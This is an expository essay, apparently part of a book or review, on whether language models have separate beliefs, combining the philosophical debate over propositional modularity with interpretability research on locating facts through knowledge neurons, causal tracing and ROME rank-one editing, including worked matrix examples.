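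Another proposal identifies a belief with an activation pattern. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on a set of values that no other proposition produces exactly. But a standing belief lasts longer than an activation pattern. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas Network A has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while that proposition is its input. This objection seems decisive against identifying standing beliefs with activation patterns, and it applies equally to language models.

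The remaining proposal is that a standing belief is a disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions last even when nothing triggers them, as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions can't be active one at a time. In Network A, the same weights would dispose it to respond one way to the hotel proposition and another way to the train proposition, and nothing would make it true that Clouseau used one disposition and not the other. People who hold that a belief is a pattern of dispositions may reply that beliefs never had to be causes in that sense. For anyone who accepts the Clouseau example, though, Ramsey and colleagues' answer works only if nobody can separate what the two dispositions depend on, which again depends on whether the network has a hidden code.

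### Shared weights and separate causes

Several critics dispute the inference that beliefs stored in shared weights cannot be separate causes. Egan points out that Ramsey and colleagues go from "no distinct part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition plays no causal role" without an argument. A representation spread over the whole network could still have effects of its own. She compares such a representation to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with a distinct effect, even if a biochemist would see the chemical structure that realises it as an arbitrary collection.

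The example is odd because this cause does have a specific location. Long before 1995, researchers had traced the disease to a change at a single position in the gene for one of the proteins in haemoglobin. But it's still true in general that a cause at one level of description doesn't have to be a natural unit at the level below.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenge the same step. They take the argument to assume that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They built a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network that lets one add or delete a single representation.

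A matrix memory of the kind that adds up outer products of keys and values is enough to make the point. Take the perpendicular keys $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, with the values $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}(0.6,\; 0.8) + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}(0.8,\; -0.6) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both items help to determine all four weights, and recalling either item uses all four. Yet multiplying $W$ by the first key returns exactly $(2, 1)$, with no contribution from the second item. Subtracting the second item's outer product changes every weight but not the first answer. We can't separate the items by looking at individual weights, but each can still be added or removed without the other, and one can be active while the other is idle.

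Ramsey objected that no feature of Forster and Saidel's model is both truly distributed and causally discrete. One could make the same objection about the matrix. If we describe its inputs along the directions of the two keys instead of the original axes, each item gets its own column, and the memory turns out to be a lookup table.

Ramsey and colleagues originally described widely distributed storage as storage in which the representations of particular propositions can't be isolated. If that is the definition, this defence rules out any counterexample, because a network with separable beliefs doesn't count as widely distributed. But then we can't tell whether a network counts just by observing that its facts share weights. We would have to try to separate the facts and fail. Ramsey was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel about whether networks with the same belief have anything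 in common, and he revised what the original paper had said.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief need not be a separate part of the system to cause an action. He counted a belief as a cause if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled whether or not they believed that cats have fur. So only the belief about the crash caused the call, however mixed together the two beliefs are in storage.

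In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train. If he had lacked that belief, he might have thought of the one about the hotel instead and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then gives the wrong result, because it doesn't count the belief about the train as a cause. Stich added that such cases are common, because people often have several independent grounds for a conclusion.

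This objection to Clark's test is correct, but an experimenter can run a better test on a network. They can record every activation in the actual run, then remove only the train belief's contribution while holding the hotel belief's contribution fixed, so that the hotel belief can't act as a backup. If the conclusion disappears, it depended on the train belief. If both beliefs contributed, removing each in turn will show how much. The experimenter must already know which contribution belongs to which belief, so the Clouseau problem is solvable if and only if the network has the kind of code that Ramsey and colleagues left open.

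### Whether people care how beliefs are stored

Other replies target the first premise. Egan accepts that people think of beliefs as inner states that have content and cause things, but she denies that people have any view about how those states are realised. Children use the concepts of belief and desire competently by age six or seven, and nothing suggests that they have opinions about cognitive architecture.

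Her position still rules out some things as believers. If Martians steered a robot by remote control so that it behaved exactly like a person, it would not be a believer, because its behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own.

In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan argues that the premise faces a dilemma. On a weak reading, it requires only that some mechanism make people's beliefs discrete, and no finding about networks conflicts with that. On a stronger reading, the mechanism itself must consist of sentence-like units with internal structure. Networks may well conflict with this requirement, but Bogdan sees no good evidence that folk psychology includes it. He adds that introspection, if it counted as evidence, would clearly favor connectionism, since his own spontaneous thinking seems to consist mostly of loose associations between half-formed ideas.

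Corbí thinks the premise exaggerates how separate people take beliefs to be. We distinguish the belief someone acted on from another that would have led to the same action. But a belief explains an action only in combination with many skills, desires and other beliefs, and if these changed enough, the content of the belief would change too. He calls this a moderate holistic constraint and thinks networks can satisfy it. A stored representation is operative when the connections that encode it are active, and passive when they are not. Often it is only partly operative.

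He also turns the argument against symbolic models, which may be too discrete to be faithful to folk psychology. Adding a belief to a mind may require many other beliefs to change, whereas adding a sentence to a list leaves the other sentences as they were.

Clark went furthest in his book *Associative Engines*, which Stich reviewed in 1994. He denies that people are committed to beliefs being causes in any straightforward sense. Anything whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by assuming that it has beliefs and desires is a candidate believer, whatever its internal structure. To exclude lookup tables and remote-controlled bodies, he adds that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich objected that his cat could hardly meet the first condition, yet his family would insist that it had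 beliefs. He also complained that everyone in the debate, himself included, had made claims about what ordinary people think without doing the experiments needed to settle the question.

Egan's version seems to me the most plausible of these replies, but it doesn't remove the problem, because she still holds that beliefs are inner causes. If Clouseau really used his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel, something must have happened in him that would have been different had he used the other. The difference may be scattered and messy, and network theory may have no name for it. But if there were no difference at all, nothing would make it true that he used one belief rather than the other. Her reply therefore rules out only the demand that beliefs be tidy, separate parts, and they could still be required to have separate effects.

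The third premise has held up least well. Scientists concluded that caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, did not exist, but nobody concludes from Ptolemy's mistakes about planets that planets don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule distinguishes the two kinds of case, and that the verdict on belief is a judgement call. The philosopher William Lycan thinks "belief" may refer to a real inner state that people know very little about, so even large errors about it would not show that it doesn't exist.

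Stich gave up the premise within about a year. He came to think that when a theory is badly wrong about the things it describes, there may be no fact about whether its terms refer to anything. On that view, eliminativism about belief is neither true nor false.

### What would count as the discovery in a transformer

The argument can be applied to GPT-J without claiming that the network models human memory. It would then show at most that GPT-J has no beliefs, whatever is true of people. The doubts about the third premise also matter less in this case, since we can deny that a particular machine has beliefs without denying that beliefs exist.

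Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code might exist, and the remaining question is whether a transformer has one. We can learn a good deal from their examples about what finding one would involve.

If a model has a separate belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that belief would have to be a state stored in the weights, though it could be scattered over many layers, as a sentence in a word processor can be scattered across memory. The model should use the same state when it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", when it gives directions to the tower from Berlin, and when it answers a question that depends on the tower's location without mentioning it. Removing the state should remove that belief and whatever the model can derive only from it, but leave other beliefs alone. The state would be too general if it supplied "Paris" for every landmark in France, and too narrow if it worked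 for only one wording.

To count as a separate belief, a stored fact would also have to pass Clouseau's test. Suppose a model has learned two facts, either of which supports some conclusion. The facts pass if an experimenter can tell which one the model used in a particular case, and can confirm this by removing that fact's contribution while holding the other's fixed. Ramsey and colleagues said it made no sense to ask which fact Network A had used on a given occasion.

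Finally, the same method should find the corresponding state in many different models, even if the state looks different in each set of weights. If every model needed its own unrelated search, the objection about a chaotic set would still hold.

Requiring a separate state for every answer the model can give would be too strict, because, as Egan points out, even symbolic theories posit separate states for only a core of people's beliefs.

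Some transformer components meet part of this standard. The key-value memories that Geva and colleagues studied and the rank-one pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues extracted are active on some occasions and inactive on others. But neither result shows that any of these components has a proposition as its content, which propositional modularity also requires.

Network A is a poor guide to such systems, mainly because it never uses one stored proposition to infer another. It takes in a complete proposition and classifies it as true or false. The closest it comes to inference is its correct answer about whether cats have legs, and even there it has no separate step of retrieving one belief and using it to reach another. The question about Clouseau may have no answer for Network A because the network does nothing like what Clouseau did. A transformer computes across many layers and positions,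 so it could retrieve a fact at one point and use it at another. Experimenters can check whether it does.

Network A sends everything through four hidden units, so every answer has to use most of the network. Feed-forward layers in language models have thousands of hidden units, so different facts could at least use different ones. Network A receives each proposition in a single fixed code, whereas a language model receives it in many wordings, so an experimenter can test whether the model uses one stored state for all of them.

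Some differences make it harder to attribute separate beliefs to a transformer than to Network A. Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on labelled truths and falsehoods, so its output is at least something like a judgement, whereas next-token training contains no such labels. Network A also uses 73 parameters to store sixteen yes-or-no answers, or about 0.2 bits per parameter, roughly a tenth of what Allen-Zhu and Li's language models held. Interference between facts should be a more serious problem in those language models.

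In 1990, nobody had a method for finding a stored proposition in a trained network, so Ramsey and colleagues could reasonably leave the burden of proof with their critics. Researchers have since tried to provide that proof, most famously with causal tracing, which tests which internal states a model needs to recall a particular fact.

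## What finding a fact's location shows

To find a fact inside a language model, researchers interfere with the model while it answers a question. They switch something off and see whether the answer gets worse, or they damage the input and see which internal state brings the answer back. They then report, for instance, that the Space Needle's location is "in" certain feed-forward layers. A report like that could be making any of four claims:

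- **Dependence.** Without this part, the model would not give the answer, or would give it a lower probability.
- **Sufficiency.** With this part intact, the model gives the answer even though something else is damaged.
- **Storage.** The weights here hold the information, and other parts only pass it along or put it into words.
- **Belief.** The state found here is the model's belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

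Part of a network can hold a fact, be sufficient to produce the answer, or be needed for the answer, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. If two layers each held a copy of the fact, either copy would be sufficient, so the answer would not depend on either one alone. When the question is where the Space Needle is, the answer surely depends on the starting vector for the token "Need", though that vector may hold nothing about Seattle.

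### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons that BERT uses to recall a fact. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward layer. The version of BERT they studied has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin". Let $P(u)$ be that probability when the neuron's activation is set to $u$ and the rest of the network runs as usual, and let $\bar u$ be the neuron's actual activation. The score is

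$$\bar u \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar u)\, d\alpha = P(\bar u) - P(0)$$

They define the score as the integral on the left, which they approximate in 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals the difference on the right, which is how much probability "Dublin" would lose if the neuron were off. The score therefore measures how much the answer depends on each neuron individually. It can miss backups completely, because two neurons that are each enough to produce "Dublin" both score zero.

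Some high-scoring neurons respond to the wording or grammar of a prompt. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in several ways, nearly nine per relation on average, and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of the wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none.

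The figure of about four neurons per fact is less informative than it seems, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the filter for each relation until the average fell between two and five. When Niu and colleagues reran the search on BERT with the filter fixed at 70 percent of the prompts, the average ranged from less than one neuron for some relations to about 29 for another.

The neurons affect the answers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Suppressing a similar number of neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered the probability by 1.5 percent. But if "Dublin" starts with a probability of 0.6, a fall of 29 percent still leaves it at about 0.43, so most of the model's support for the answer comes from elsewhere. In tests by Yao and colleagues, which Niu and colleagues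 cite, editing such neurons produced the intended new answer in 2 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

Dai and colleagues also checked which texts activate the neurons. For the fact about Dublin, sentences that call Dublin the capital of Ireland activated the neurons most strongly, and a sentence about Dublin as an iconic destination activated them much less. The neurons therefore respond to more than the two names occurring together. But they might still be responding to the word "capital" near the word "Ireland", rather than to the proposition that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

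### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues started from damage and looked for what repairs it. In causal tracing, the experimenter runs the model three times. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter records every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually ruins the answer. The last run has the same noise, but at one position and one layer the experimenter puts back the vector from the clean run and lets the model finish. The effect of that vector is the amount of probability it recovers:

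$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

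These results show that restoring a vector can be sufficient to recover the answer, but this can happen even if the vector doesn't store the fact. For example, restoring the starting vectors of all the subject's tokens would recover the answer completely because it would remove the noise, but this wouldn't show that those vectors store the Space Needle's location. The vector at layer 15 could likewise carry only the information that the subject is the Space Needle, with later layers supplying the city.

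Meng and colleagues addressed this with a further experiment, in which they restored a vector as before but held the feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. So the feed-forward layers in between must add something before the vector at "Needle" can lead to "Seattle". This is their best evidence that the middle layers look up facts and don't just pass along the subject's identity.

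"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

The pattern is clearer in averages than in individual cases. Niu and colleagues found that many traces for single facts don't separate into an early feed-forward site and a late attention site. When they traced subject-verb agreement, the feed-forward effects peaked in later layers than the attention effects.

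### The stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how information gets from the subject to the answer. Only attention can carry it there, so they blocked attention by setting the attention score $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero in every head of a layer, which stops position $i$ from receiving anything from position $j$ at that layer. They blocked several adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model recalled correctly.

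Blocking the last position's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent in earlier layers. So the last position receives the relation first and the information about the subject later.

The vector at the subject's last token acquires information about the subject. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into scores over the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose from layer to layer and reached nearly half. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". By removing the contributions of different layers,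 they found that the early feed-forward layers were the main source of this information.

Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that the relation specifies. Geva and colleagues saw this in about 70 percent of the predictions. On this account, when GPT-J processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", the vector at "Tower" gains information about many things connected to the tower, the last position receives the information that the relation is location, and a head extracts "Paris".

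A model's answer depends on parts that do different jobs. An attention head that extracts cities for thousands of subjects may be essential to recalling where the Eiffel Tower is without storing anything about the tower. However, Geva and colleagues found that these extracting heads often have mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights, so some heads may store facts too.

How much each component contributes to recall also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but found that models based on Alibaba's Qwen relied more on attention than on feed-forward layers to recall facts.

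Some language models don't work from left to right. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in any set of hidden tokens, and each position can attend to words on both sides. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They corrupted the input by hiding the subject instead of adding noise.

Restoring the attention output of LLaDA's first layer recovered 0.24 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Restoring the outputs of the next eight feed-forward layers recovered 0.78, and restoring both recovered 0.94. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation, the first layer's attention kept 84 percent of its effect. So in these models, the relation reaches the subject before the lookup. The process also works in reverse. When the object is visible and the subject is hidden,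 the relation reaches the object, and the early feed-forward layers retrieve the subject.

Their experiments also expose a weakness in causal tracing, in which experimenters often restore a window of several adjacent layers at once. With a window of ten layers, LLaDA appeared to have a second important site in layers 18 to 25. When the feed-forward layers were restored one at a time, none at either site had an effect above about 0.03. Guo, Mao and Guo concluded that the late site was only the sum of many small, redundant contributions. The results still support an early lookup, but only as the combined effect of a block of layers.

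### Whether an edit confirms the location

These results concern activations, so researchers have to connect them to the weights to show that a fact is stored somewhere. The obvious test is to change the weights at that location and see whether the answer changes. Meng and colleagues edited a middle feed-forward layer in this way and took the edit's success as support for their account of storage.

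In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they used causal tracing to measure each layer's effect, then made Meng and colleagues' edit at different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at the layers with large tracing effects for that fact.

The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was slightly negative, at $-0.13$. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Many of the facts seemed to be in layers well outside the range that researchers usually edit, yet edits within that range still changed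 them.

The edits left little variation to explain, which might have hidden a correlation. On average, they achieved 99 percent of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and above 96 percent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But the researchers also tried weaker methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these conditions, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, about 59 percent on average, and the tracing results still added at most 3.2 percent.

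Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A change in one layer can then override what other layers contribute, whether or not the changed layer stored the fact. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it undermines their use of the edit as evidence of where the fact was stored. If an edit would have worked at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is no reason to think that the fact was at layer 6. The tracing results could still correctly show where the activations carry the information. Hase and colleagues also caution that they studied only two models, and that models larger than GPT-J may behave differently.

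Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an even starker example, though it concerns a general tendency to answer truthfully, not a single fact. The language model Alpaca-7B has 1,024 attention heads. Using a method from earlier research, they trained a probe on each head, a simple classifier that separates true answers from false ones based on the head's activations. They picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs in the direction associated with true answers, which made the model more truthful. The same procedure with 16 random heads did much worse, which looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

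But the size and direction of the shift came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so the comparison favoured the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location by training a rank-one change that could act only through the heads being tested. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. They then tried 24 heads, picked at random, one at a time. Five of them matched the full training, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

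A successful edit shows only that the behaviour can be controlled from that location. To show more, an experimenter has to find that equally good edits fail elsewhere. A fact about one tower could be more local than truthfulness is, but this would be risky to assume, since edits could insert new facts at almost every layer of GPT-J.

### The case for targeting the lookup

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best case that location matters in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute this to how it chooses locations. Causal tracing measures effects on the final output, so it tends to favour the parts of the network that extract an answer over those that supply the information. Editing the extraction parts may change the answer to one kind of question but leave the original fact available for others.

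They looked for the lookup stage directly in three models with seven to nine billion weights (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then trained the models to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the weights in those layers. For comparison, they repeated this training at locations chosen by causal tracing, at random locations with the same number of weights, and in the whole model.

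All the training prompts asked for the sport in the same format. When the test used multiple-choice questions instead, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful degree. These edits beat the others by more than 40 percent in how often the model chose the new sport.

They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Since one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, an answer that returned without being retaught was probably still in the model. Retraining recovered as much as 63 percent of the lost accuracy when the edits had been made at the locations found by causal tracing, but only about 20 percent when they had been made in the lookup layers. After edits at the causal-tracing locations, probes on the early layers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly.

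These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who tested whether the model gave the new answer to the original prompt and close paraphrases of it. Editing almost any layer can change the answer to those prompts. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer could still be retrieved in another way, and found that the choice of layer made a large difference. Their experiment is the best evidence here for the storage claim because it also includes the comparison with random locations that Wang and Veitch's argument makes necessary.

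Guo and colleagues' evidence has limits, however. When they changed every player of one sport to golf, edits at most locations worked about equally well, and the relearning test was informative only for the edits to selected athletes. More importantly, all the athletes share the same lookup layers, so the study located where the models look up a kind of fact. Someone who thinks the model has separate beliefs would need a separate place for each fact, which the study did not find.

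### From a located state to a belief

Even if causal tracing is right about the activations and the middle feed-forward layers store the fact, it would be a mistake to call the state that tracing finds a belief about where the Space Needle is.

In a left-to-right model, the vector at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. So the vector at the end of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the text continues with "is in downtown", "was designed by" or "is not in". If that vector were the belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle, it would also be every other belief the model had about the Space Needle. At most, the belief could be one component of the vector, which an experimenter could remove without disturbing the rest. Restoring the whole vector can't show whether there is such a component.

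Some of what the vector contains doesn't look like belief either. In GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". It is hard to see what the model could believe about Sukarno and Bangkok. More likely, the enriched vector holds words that tend to occur in similar contexts, and a later step has to select from them.

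Diffusion models have the opposite problem. Their lookup state already includes the relation, so it is closer to a single proposition, but it changes with the relation's wording and the question's direction. Guo, Mao and Guo describe the questions about one fact as occupying a region of possible states instead of a point. To make an edit survive rewording, they averaged over many partly hidden versions of the statement, and they had to edit the reverse direction separately. If these models believe that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the belief is not any one of those states. It might be whatever in the weights makes them all lead to the right answer, though whether that is enough for belief depends on the theory of belief.

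Niu and colleagues base their case against stored knowledge partly on the two neurons that the search found for grammatical number in BERT. Both were in the upper layers, like the neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search had not used.

The search also succeeded on grammar, so concentration in a few neurons isn't unique to facts. The neurons for facts could still hold facts, because the same kind of storage could serve both. It is more telling that suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with a plural one. The neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than the rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons changed which word the model rated more likely in at most about 5 percent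 of cases.

For the other part of their case, they ran two tests of Meng and colleagues' edit on GPT-2 XL and on LLaMA-2, a model with seven billion weights. The edit almost always succeeded on the prompt it was made for but did much worse on both tests.

A symmetry test checks whether an edited fact also holds when the prompt reverses it. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This is too strict as a test of belief, because the edit doesn't imply that Rome is no longer the capital of Italy, and someone who thought Rome was the capital of both countries might well mention Italy first. A fairer test runs in the other direction, with an edit that makes Ottawa the capital of Italy. A model that still names Rome when asked for Italy's capital has missed a likely consequence of the edit, since countries rarely have two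 capitals.

The other test is whether an edit carries over to synonyms. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it recommended a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Someone who sincerely came to believe that lawyers treat toothache would not send a person with tooth pain to a dentist, so the edit seems to have changed the model's response to the word "toothache".

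Niu and colleagues take failures like this as evidence that the layers store only patterns of word use. But before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist under all three descriptions, so only the replacement answer failed to hold across synonyms. The test shows that the edit did not replace everything that had produced the original answer. It leaves open whether the original was knowledge.

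## What a rank-one edit changes inside the network

After the edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "odontalgia". The algebra of the edit explains how that can happen. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, $W_{proj}$, as an associative memory and changes what that matrix returns for one key. The editor finds a key for the subject and a value that produces the new answer, then computes the new matrix.

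### Choosing the key and the value

The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at the last token of the subject's name, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower". Like every vector at that token, it is unaffected by the words after the name. The words before the name do affect it, so Meng and colleagues put short random texts there and average the resulting keys. Without this step, the edit's overall score on their tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

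An edit therefore applies to every rewording that changes only what follows the name. It may not carry over to rewordings that change the name itself, such as "odontalgia" for "toothache", because the two names produce different keys and nothing in the method makes those keys similar.

The value $v_*$ takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector will make the network answer "Rome". ROME finds one by gradient descent. The editor runs the network with a trial vector $z$ in place of the layer's real output at "Tower", and adjusts $z$ (leaving the weights alone) to reduce

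$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and each $x_j$ is one of the random texts. The first term is small when "Rome" is likely. The second term grows as the predictions after $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a", differ more from those of the unedited model. It is meant to keep the edit from changing what kind of thing the model treats the Eiffel Tower as.

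That safeguard covers only one prompt. The layer will output the new vector at "Tower" whatever the question is, so an edit to the tower's location can also affect answers about its height or designer. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this kind of change essence drift.

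### Solving for the new matrix

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the matrix already handles, and the columns of $V$ the values it should return for them. ROME assumes that $W$ already fits these pairs with the smallest possible squared error, which means that

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The new matrix $\hat W$ should also fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. The standard way to impose such a condition is to add it to the error with a vector of multipliers, $\Lambda$:

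$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation removes $V$. If we write $C$ for $KK^T$ and assume that it has an inverse, the result is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where the formula for $\Lambda$ comes from applying $\hat W$ to $k_*$ and requiring the answer to be $v_*$. Its numerator is the difference between the new value and what the matrix returns now. The change to $W$ is a single outer product, which gives the method its name.

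Since $V$ has dropped out, the editor needs only $C$, which records how strongly typical keys use each direction, and doesn't need to know any of the facts in the matrix. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys, taken from every kind of token in random Wikipedia articles. Minimizing the total change in what the matrix returns for those keys gives the same formula, whether or not $W$ was a good fit to anything. So ROME protects the matrix's average behaviour on ordinary text, rather than a specified list of facts.

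A small example shows the effect. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, meaning that typical keys use every direction equally, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first entry of an output counts towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". The Eiffel Tower has the key $(1, 0)$, which returns $(2, 0)$, and the Colosseum has the key $(0, 1)$, which returns $(0, 3)$. To move the tower to Rome, we set $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 5)$. Then $\Lambda = (0, 5) - (2, 0) = (-2, 5)$, and

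$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}(1,\; 0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The tower's key now returns $(0, 5)$, and the Colosseum's still returns $(0, 3)$. The key $(0.8, 0.6)$ used to return $(1.6, 1.8)$ and now returns $(0, 5.8)$. It has moved by $(-1.6, 4)$, which is 0.8 times $\Lambda$, because its dot product with $k_*$ is 0.8. In general, a key $k$ moves by this fraction of the full edit:

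$$\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

A key's overlap with $k_*$ determines both how far an edit spreads to paraphrases and how much it damages neighbouring facts. The key $(0.8, -0.6)$ also has an overlap of 0.8. Its output was $(1.6, -1.8)$ before the edit, so "Paris" won, and is $(0, 2.2)$ afterward, so "Rome" wins. The result is the same whether the key comes from the tower's name in an unusual sentence, where the editor wanted the change, or from the Louvre, which the network now wrongly places in Rome. An edit can spread widely without doing damage only if the earlier layers make the tower's various keys overlap more with one another than with the Louvre's.

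In a real network, $C$ is not the identity. Suppose typical keys use the first direction more heavily, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the editor wants to change the output for the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. With the identity, the output for $(1, 0)$ would change by 0.8 of the edit and the output for $(0, 1)$ by 0.6. With this $C$, they change by about 0.38 and 1.15. The edit now acts more on the direction that ordinary text rarely uses. This protects common keys but can change the output for a rare key more than the output for the target key.

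An edit can also fail when the denominator of $\Lambda$ is very small, because this makes the whole update very large. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, which presents a tool for inspecting edits, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) reproduced such a failure in GPT-2 XL. They edited the model to place China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with the single token "China". Earlier research had linked single-token subjects at the start of a prompt to this problem. The denominator and the size of the update were both three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Similar edits to "Sri Lanka" at the start of a prompt and "Germany" in the middle of one did not cause this damage.

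### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the original. They checked this on the prompt used for the edit and two paraphrases. They also tested ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects with the same original answer, such as the Louvre when the edit is about the Eiffel Tower. They chose neighbours instead of random subjects because they expected the neighbours' vectors to lie close to the edited subject's, where an edit is most likely to affect other subjects.

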